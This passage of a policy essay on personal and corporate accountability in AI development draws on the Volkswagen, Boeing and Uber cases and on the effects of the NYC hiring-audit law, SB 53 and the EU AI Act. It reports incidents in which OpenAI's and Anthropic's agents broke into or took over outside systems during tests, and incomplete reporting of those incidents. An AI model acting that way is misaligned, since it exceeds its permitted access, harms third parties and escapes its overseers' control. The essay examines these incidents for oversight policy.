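| Rupert Stadler | Chief executive of Audi | Left rigged cars on sale after the scandal broke | 1 year 9 months, suspended, and a €1.1 million fine |

The two American sentences are the most instructive. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy*, Liang calibrated the software to recognise the tests and helped colleagues lie about it for years. According to the department's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison*, Schmidt learned of the cheating only in the summer of 2015. He then met regulators twice, on his managers' instructions, and sought approval for more cars without telling them why emissions on the road were so high. Schmidt's sentence was more than twice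 as long as Liang's, although he had not helped build the software. Liang's cooperation with investigators explains some of the difference. Prison was Schmidt's main punishment, since his financial penalty was less than 0.3 per cent of the $150 million in losses he admitted that he and the others had caused.

A Braunschweig court convicted Hadler, Jelden, Neusser and a fourth man, a former department head, in May 2025. Claims Journal (2025) reports the presiding judge's reasons. Jelden had attended the 2006 meeting where three men decided to go ahead. Hadler got the longest term because his superiors listened to him: "He had the capacity to stop things." The department head had been the first to admit the cheating to American authorities, and received a suspended sentence. The judge was therefore able to divide responsibility among the men by asking when each one knew and what he could have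 done about it.

But he also said that many others at Volkswagen had taken part. Prosecutors had dropped dozens of investigations or let the suspects settle, and the defendants complained that they were scapegoats. *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025) reports that the most senior suspect, former chief executive Martin Winterkorn, denies wrongdoing and that the court suspended his case because of his health. Stadler's sentence followed a plea deal, DW reports.

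The prosecutions have also been very slow. Regulators exposed the fraud in 2015. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre* reports that the last big criminal trial opened on 24 November 2026, with six defendants and hearings planned until December 2028. The 2025 verdict is still under appeal. An AI developer would replace its models many times in 13 years, so criminal trials will rarely correct its methods, though they can still punish its staff.

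### The pilot whom a jury acquitted

Mark Forkner was Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX and helped determine how much training other pilots would need. Prosecutors accused him of misleading the Federal Aviation Administration, which then required only a short computer course. Simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per aircraft. The main evidence was a message to a colleague in which Forkner said he had unknowingly misled the regulator.

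The word "unknowingly" helped the defence as much as the prosecution. Koenig's *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA* reports that Forkner's lawyers said Boeing's engineers had never told him about changes to MCAS, the flight software involved in both crashes. In March 2022 the jury took less than two hours to acquit him on four counts of wire fraud. One juror said the affair was more of a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", according to FLYING's *Former Boeing Tech Pilot Found Not Guilty in 737 Max Case*. Prosecutors charged no other Boeing employee, and the company had already agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement.

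Knowledge is the clearest difference between Forkner and the Volkswagen defendants. Schmidt admitted that he knew the truth when he met the regulators, while prosecutors could not prove that Forkner did. The comparison has limits, because Liang, Schmidt and Stadler all made admissions in plea deals, so no jury decided their cases. Prosecutors also choose the cases they expect to win. Still, the comparison suggests how courts might treat AI staff. A manager would be in Schmidt's position if she told a regulator that a model had passed a test she knew it had failed, but in Forkner's if she unknowingly passed on a false result from another team.

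### The safety driver in Uber's test car

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. FOX 29's *Driver in deadly Tempe Uber crash pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that prosecutors said she was streaming a television show on her phone. They charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

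DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) notes that federal investigators named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the main cause. But they also criticised Uber. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. It had also cut the crew from two people to one and did little to check that this person stayed alert. A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company.

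Vasquez was in the position that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In a 2019 article, Elish argued that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure and so protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator has limited control, but she is visible, and a jury can understand her mistake more easily than a fault in the software.

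Vasquez was at fault, since watching the road was her job, but Elish's point is that others escape blame. People are bad at monitoring a machine that almost always works, and Uber designed a job that required it. A recruiter who approves an AI system's rankings, or an engineer who supervises hundreds of AI agents, could be put in the same position. If overseers lack the time or authority to do the job, their main function may be to take the blame. A law that requires human oversight should therefore also require the company to provide both, as the EU AI Act partly does.

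### Naming senior people in advance

Thompson proposes assigning responsibility before anything goes wrong. An organisation would name people to watch for and correct weaknesses in its structure. If they neglected this duty, it would be clear whom to blame for a disaster, even if many people had contributed to it. He wants these overseers to be independent and well informed, but admits that the two conflict, because the best information comes from colleagues and friends inside the organisation.

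Britain adopted a version of this for banks after the financial crisis. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that top bankers had avoided blame by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in March 2016 and later spread to most financial firms. It has three parts:

- **Senior managers.** A regulator must approve each one, and each has a written statement of what he or she is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.
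- **Certified staff.** The firm itself must confirm every year that other employees who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs.
- **Conduct rules.** Nearly all staff must act with integrity and care, and be open with regulators.

Parliament originally required senior managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps. The government dropped this requirement before it took effect, so the regulator must prove that they failed to take them.

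The case closest to AI is a computer migration at the bank TSB. In April 2018 the bank moved about five million customers to a new platform, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620, because he had not done enough to check a supplier's assurances that it was ready. Forkner's defence that other people had not told him would have been much weaker under a rule like this, because finding out was part of Abarca's job. The regulator also did not have to prove that Abarca had lied, because it fined him for carelessness.

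Most of the evidence that the regime has improved banking is opinion. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run it, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said it was having a positive effect on behaviour. But firms have a reason to please their regulator, and every British bank came under the regime at the same time, so there is no similar group to compare them with. Regulators have penalised few senior managers, which could mean either that the threat works or that it is empty. Firms complain about paperwork and slow approvals, and in July 2025 the Treasury proposed changes meant to halve the burden while keeping the core of the regime.

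The regime already applies to bank executives whose firms use AI, but not to the companies that develop it. BCS has proposed something milder for technology companies. FutureScot reports that BCS wants chief executives and directors who make decisions about AI to share accountability with their technical staff, and large organisations to publish their policies on the ethical use of AI. Its 2024 manifesto also proposed a public register for people in senior technology jobs, according to ITPro's *'Unethical' tech leaders should be struck off like negligent doctors*. Removal from the register would be a weak threat to an executive whose employer does not require registration.

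A stronger law could make frontier developers name one executive for each important duty, such as protecting model weights, testing before internal deployment and reporting incidents. In the poisoning example, the executive in charge of testing would have had to ask which languages the tests covered. The choice of executive matters because a compliance officer with no control over budgets or release dates would be another crumple zone, blamed for decisions that other people made.

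### Criminal penalties for AI work

Legislators have been wary of threatening AI developers with prison for dishonesty. California's vetoed SB 1047 originally would have required developers to certify their safety measures under penalty of perjury, but its author removed the criminal penalty in August 2024 after the industry objected. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the company pays the fines.

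Other fields are stricter with executives. Since 2002, the heads of listed American companies have had to certify their financial reports personally, and those who wilfully certify a false report can face up to 20 years in prison. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 makes some senior managers of internet companies criminally liable if their company fails to give the regulator the information it has demanded. Executives can comply with both laws without having to predict accidents. A similar rule could apply to the safety reports that frontier AI developers already publish.

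Some bills, such as the Tennessee proposal on chatbots that offer emotional support, would instead punish people for certain kinds of AI work. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced the harshest in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors with a cheap and capable model. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would ban imports of Chinese AI technology, exports of American AI technology to China, and joint research with Chinese institutions. People who broke the trade bans could face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

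Supporters of such a bill can argue that American researchers should not help a rival's military, and that a fine means little to a rich company. The bill would be fairly easy to enforce against one person, because prosecutors would need to prove contact with China rather than responsibility for an accident. But contact with China is a poor proxy for harm. Critics noted that the import ban might cover anyone who downloaded DeepSeek's model. The best open-weight model is now Chinese, so a security researcher who downloaded it to find its weaknesses could risk a longer sentence than any of the Volkswagen defendants received. Export controls on particular chips and technologies are a narrower way to pursue the same aim.

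### Engineers who object

Penalties for concealment work only if somebody, usually an employee, reveals what a company has hidden. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that forbade them to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

Ordinary American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a breach of the law. They are little help in AI, where much of what worries engineers is legal. SB 53 partly fills this gap by protecting staff who reasonably believe that a frontier developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety through a catastrophic risk, even if nothing illegal has happened. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel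 and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what has been done about their report. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The protection is narrow, though. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not cover outside contractors or a programmer on the product team who notices the danger. It also does not cover warnings to the press.

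The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect employees and contractors in any job who report a serious danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security. A worker fired for reporting could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and a confidentiality agreement could not waive these rights. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

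Whistleblower laws assume that one person knows about a particular wrong. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies raised a broader concern in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. SB 53 would probably not protect them, because they were asking for a policy rather than reporting a hidden danger.

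Their numbers gave them some protection instead. A company can dismiss one engineer quietly, but it can't easily replace hundreds whom its competitors would quickly hire. Staff used this leverage in 2018, when several thousand Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. The 2026 letter, however, asked for government action, which employers cannot grant. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, though it is unclear how much the letter influenced him. The letter still weakens the idea that regulators and engineers are natural opponents, since many of the people a licensing law would bind were asking for limits on their own industry.

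### Would people hide their mistakes?

Personal liability gives people who fear punishment a reason not to report their errors, and others cannot learn from errors they never hear about. Suppose a fault appears ten times, to ten different engineers, before it causes a serious accident. If each engineer has a 30 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 97 per cent. If fear cuts each engineer's chance to 5 per cent, the company has only a 40 per cent chance of hearing about the fault in time.

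Aviation has dealt with this by protecting people who report. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA. If they do so within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, but not for crimes or accidents. Denmark went further in 2001 with a law that protected air traffic controllers who reported errors. According to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of the Danish air traffic service, reports rose from about 15 in the year before the change to more than 900 in the year after. The increase suggests that controllers had been leaving many errors unreported, though it does not prove that flying became safer.

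The Forkner case shows how a prosecution could have the opposite effect. Prosecutors relied on candid messages to a colleague, and an engineer who followed the trial might decide never to put a doubt in writing. This is a strong argument against criminal penalties for errors of judgement, but a weaker one against penalties for lying to a regulator, which an honest person can avoid by speaking up. Even then, the law has to give someone who has already lied a reason to stop, as judges did when they gave Liang and the Volkswagen department head credit for cooperating.

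AI law has no equivalent of the pilots' system yet. If an engineer reports a danger that her own mistake created, SB 53 does not stop the company from dismissing her for the mistake.

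## Have AI rules changed what companies do?

A few AI rules have been in force long enough for outsiders to check whether companies obey them. The best-studied is a New York City law on hiring software, which has applied since July 2023. The rules on frontier models are much newer, and so far they have produced many documents but very few measurements of what companies do.

### Hiring audits in New York

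New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. Each year an independent auditor must test the tool for bias by race and sex, and the employer must post the results online and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 42 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.84. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city law sets no minimum.

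*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students acting as job seekers searched for the required documents from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audits (5 per cent of employers) and 13 notices to applicants (3 per cent). Employers with no audit online did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if recruiters rely on its score alone, give the score more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and only one of them will need an audit. Each employer decides whether the law covers its tool, and outsiders cannot check. One that posts no audit may have no such tool, may think it is exempt, or may be hiding a bad result.

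Nearly all the audits that the students found had ratios above 0.8. That may be because the tools are fair, but employers with worse results also had good reason not to publish them. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost far more.

Posted audits were still rare a year later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Some of the rest may not use a tool the law covers, or may have no jobs in New York.

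The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, then audited the city's enforcement of the law. His December 2025 report called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found 17 potential cases. The 32 companies were not a random sample, so the figures do not give a citywide rate, but they show that the department missed most of the potential cases. The department also relied on complaints, and applicants who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,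 NYC Promises Improvements*.

This is the best evidence for the sceptics, because a law that attracted worldwide attention produced a few dozen public reports. But it shows only how much employers disclosed, and nobody knows whether hiring in New York became more or less fair. Much of the failure comes from choices legislators could reverse. They let employers decide whether the law applied to them and put no duty on the software vendors, who hold most of the data an auditor needs.

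### Promises to the White House

For comparison, voluntary commitments show what companies do when no law compels them. In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight promises about testing, security and openness, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems, and looks for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

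The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may guard its weights well and say nothing, because describing its defences would help thieves. Some of the companies that scored zero build few models of their own, so the promise hardly applied to them. The study also has no scores from before 2023, so it cannot show that the promises changed anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a commitment.

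High scores are not evidence of safety. OpenAI had the highest score in this study, and its agents broke into Hugging Face 19 months after the period the study covered.

### The frontier laws' first documents

California's SB 53 has required part of this voluntary practice since January 2026. In December 2025, Anthropic published the safety framework that the law requires, but it had followed a similar voluntary policy since 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had frameworks before the law existed. xAI, which had been slow to write one, published its framework in August 2025, a month before Governor Newsom signed the bill. The existence of these documents is therefore weak evidence that SB 53 changed anything.

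The main change under SB 53 is that companies must now follow what they publish. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI rated as highly capable at hacking. The group said that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model, and that the company had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also act on their own for long periods. SB 53 makes this a legal question rather than just an argument about a broken promise, but companies can still word their own rules loosely. The attorney general has not announced any action over the complaint.

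California had not announced a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. Its lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, so there is no compliance to measure yet.

Reviewers have found the documents uneven, and Bullock, for example, complained that xAI's framework was brief and general. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, treats SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for better laws later. Companies design their own precautions and disclose them, and the government checks what they say. The report calls the law a critical first step, but says that California still needs more people who can test companies' claims and better information about serious incidents. Its sympathetic tone deserves some caution, since one of its writers now works for Anthropic and another for the state office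 that receives the companies' reports. The state seems to want more than disclosure. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards.

Outsiders can learn less from the European rules. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models send their safety frameworks and reports on each large model to the European Commission's AI Office, but they usually have to publish at most a summary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI set out how its practices matched the code two days before the Commission's power to fine began, but this was the company's own description.

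The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broader measure compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on how much they disclose about their data, models and effects. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, even though the EU's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. Part of the fall came from changes to the index, because the researchers made the questions harder and changed the list of companies. Even so, there is little sign of a surge in openness in these figures.

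### Who reported OpenAI's incidents?

Incident reports are a better test than frameworks because they require a company to disclose something embarrassing. In 2026 the public learned of three cases in which OpenAI's agents had misused outside websites or systems, and outsiders revealed each one first.

| Incident | How it became public | Formal report to the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI named its own models five days later. | Yes |
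| Takeover of a dormant German wiki, where agents left about 18,000 posts | Outside researchers found it. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. | Accounts conflict |
| Use of RubyGems, a public store of software, in May | Outside researchers revealed it in September. | No, as of 18 September |

The first row draws on The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving a report but would not say when it arrived. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says OpenAI had not reported the wiki case. The timing matters because the agents occupied the wiki in the spring, and the AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported without undue delay.

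The act may not have required OpenAI to report any of these cases. Its exemption for research before release may cover the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI said an unreleased model was chiefly responsible. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* concludes there was no clear duty to report it. The act also does not say how bad an incident must be before it has to be reported. The code of practice gives companies five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web points out that nobody has shown any measurable harm from the wiki takeover, so neither deadline clearly applied. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. Euractiv infers that the company reads "serious incident"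 narrowly.

OpenAI reported an attack that the law may not have covered, but did not report at least one less serious case. The law may have encouraged that report without clearly requiring it. But Hugging Face had already published its account and gone to the police, so OpenAI had little left to keep secret.

American rules give outsiders even less to compare. No federal law requires developers to report such incidents. California's SB 53 does, but it keeps the reports out of the public record, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one about Hugging Face. In Brussels, journalists could at least ask the Commission whether it had received a report. From 2027, California must publish anonymized annual summaries. If the figures in California's lawsuit are right, OpenAI told the public about at most roughly a third of the incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests.

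OpenAI changed its conduct during the scandal. On 16 September it disclosed further cases and announced an internal system for faster reporting of misbehaviour by its models. Press coverage, pressure from its own staff and fear of regulators all pushed it to change at the same time, and there is no way to tell how much each contributed.

### Europe's first investigations

The Commission has moved faster than New York City did. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in Europe, describes these requests from experience in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office expected companies to have their documents ready, to have appointed a representative in the EU, and either to have signed the code or to comply in some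 other way. Developers of the largest models had to answer extra questions about risk. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside systems during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). That judgement is the nearest thing yet to an official verdict on the companies' paperwork.

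*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises what the Commission asked: how many incidents there had been, whether they affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. A company that loses could be fined up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. By 6 December the Commission had fined nobody, and its spokesperson said it was still assessing the replies.

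The research exemption could defeat the case, since both companies' incidents happened during tests. Officials may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own research, but lawyers doubt that the act covers this. Staffing is another limit. Agence Europe reported before enforcement began that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. In an open letter that Uuk quotes, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament say that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to get better at checking such claims, for instance about test results and computing power.

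### When regulators name a company

Rules have had their clearest effects when an authority told a specific company to make a specific change. Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, and OpenAI responded with changes within a month. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of the Commerce Department's letter in June 2026.

A third case is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Around the start of 2026, users had it produce large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and on 12 January Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation. Two days later X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The company had known about the images for weeks and acted only when governments did, so it's reasonable to credit the governments. The change was real but incomplete,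 since reporters who tested Grok afterwards could still obtain some such images.

These cases are good evidence that law can influence AI companies. They also suggest that Local Law 144 did so little because few employers had reason to think the city was looking at them in particular. But the comparison makes orders against individual companies look more effective than they are, because journalists pay more attention to a dramatic order and its result than to orders that companies quietly ignore or negotiate away.

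### What have the rules cost?

Critics of European regulation point to products that arrived late or not at all. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-handling models in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. The 2025 licence for its Llama 4 models still excluded companies based there. Meta's AI assistant reached the EU in March 2025, about 18 months after its American launch. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones roughly five months after American ones.

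Europeans did lose access to these products for a time, but the AI Act was rarely the main cause. Meta's dispute was mostly about privacy law and whether it could train on Europeans' posts. Apple blamed a competition law, the Digital Markets Act. Both companies were also lobbying against European rules and had an interest in drawing attention to the lost access. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in Europe at the same time as elsewhere, although the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models had just taken effect.

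The figures on compliance spending are mainly forecasts. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that the developer of a typical high-risk system, sold for €170,000, would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on having the system checked, or 5 to 9 per cent of the price in total. A company without a quality-management system would also need one, at an estimated €193,000 to €330,000. This fixed cost is what hurts small firms, because they have fewer products to spread it over. At the lower figure, a firm that sells 20 different systems pays under €10,000 for each, while a start-up with one product pays the full €193,000.

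The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the act, used the same research to predict a total cost of €31 billion over five years. The original researchers objected that the think tank had misused their figures, partly by applying the cost of a quality-management system to companies that already had one. Nobody can settle the argument with data yet, because the duties for high-risk systems have not begun.

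The best measurements come from Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied about four million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that the law drove out about a third of the apps and halved the number of new ones. Many of the apps that left had few users, but the researchers argue that some of the new apps that were never released would have been successful. Mert Demirer and colleagues compared European companies with similar American ones and found that two years after the law took effect, the European companies stored 26 per cent less data than they otherwise would have, a reduction that was partly intended.

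The GDPR covers far more businesses than the frontier laws do, so these results are a reason to worry about the AI Act's high-risk duties rather than about SB 53. SB 53 probably adds only trivial costs for a large developer that already had a safety framework, which also limits how much the law can have changed what that developer does.

### Would companies have acted anyway?

Almost none of the findings so far can separate the effect of a law from the other pressures on companies. If a company publishes a safety framework after a law requires one, customers, insurers, employees and its own fear of an accident may have led it to do the same without the law. The frontier laws are especially hard to evaluate because they apply to a handful of companies that all face the same pressures at once. Comparing states does not help much. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how California,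 New York and Illinois all passed laws built on disclosure, frameworks and incident reports. A developer is very unlikely to write a more careful framework for Illinois than for Ohio, so it behaves the same way in states with and without a law.

Timing can also hide a law's effect, because companies that expect a law often change before it comes into force. If xAI wrote its framework in August 2025 because it expected SB 53, comparing its conduct before and after January 2026 would miss that effect.

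Harm that a law prevents cannot be observed, so the law's effect is hard to measure. Suppose, using invented figures, that a law halves the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 90 per cent with the law and 82 per cent without it, so a decade without one would be weak evidence that the law worked. One catastrophe would not prove that the law had failed either, because the law reduces the risk without eliminating it.

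Counts of reported incidents are also a misleading measure of safety, because they rise when reporting improves, as they did in Danish air traffic control. A regulator that took the rise to mean safety was getting worse would punish companies for reporting honestly.

### A study that could tell

A firm answer would be easiest to get for hiring software, because thousands of employers use it. New York could choose 2,000 employers at random and inspect a randomly chosen half of them in the first year. Inspectors would need the power to check which tools each employer uses, so that employers could no longer decide in private that the law did not apply to them. Comparing the two halves a year later would show how much inspection changes compliance.

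Researchers could test whether applicants benefit by sending employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Patrick Kline and colleagues did this with about 83,000 applications to large American companies. About a quarter of all applications got a reply, and those with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to get one. At those rates, researchers would need roughly 200,000 applications to have a good chance of detecting that inspections had halved the gap. Running the same matched CVs directly through the employers' software would be far cheaper and wouldn't take up recruiters' time, but it wouldn't show how recruiters use the scores.

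There are too few frontier developers for an experiment of this kind, since researchers would learn almost nothing from randomly splitting eight companies. They could instead take many measurements inside each company. Every quarter, an inspector with full access would draw a random sample of a developer's internal records, identify the reportable incidents, and calculate the share the company had reported. California's figures on OpenAI's incidents are one rough measurement of this kind. The inspector could also record how often a company finished its planned tests before using a model internally, and how often a bad result delayed a release.

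The measurements would have to begin well before companies expect a new duty. They would be most informative if the duty took effect on different dates for different companies, in random order. Legislators would probably resist that, because it would leave some dangerous models under the old rules for longer. Developers might also respond by keeping fewer records, so the law would have to specify what they must log for the measurements to be reliable.
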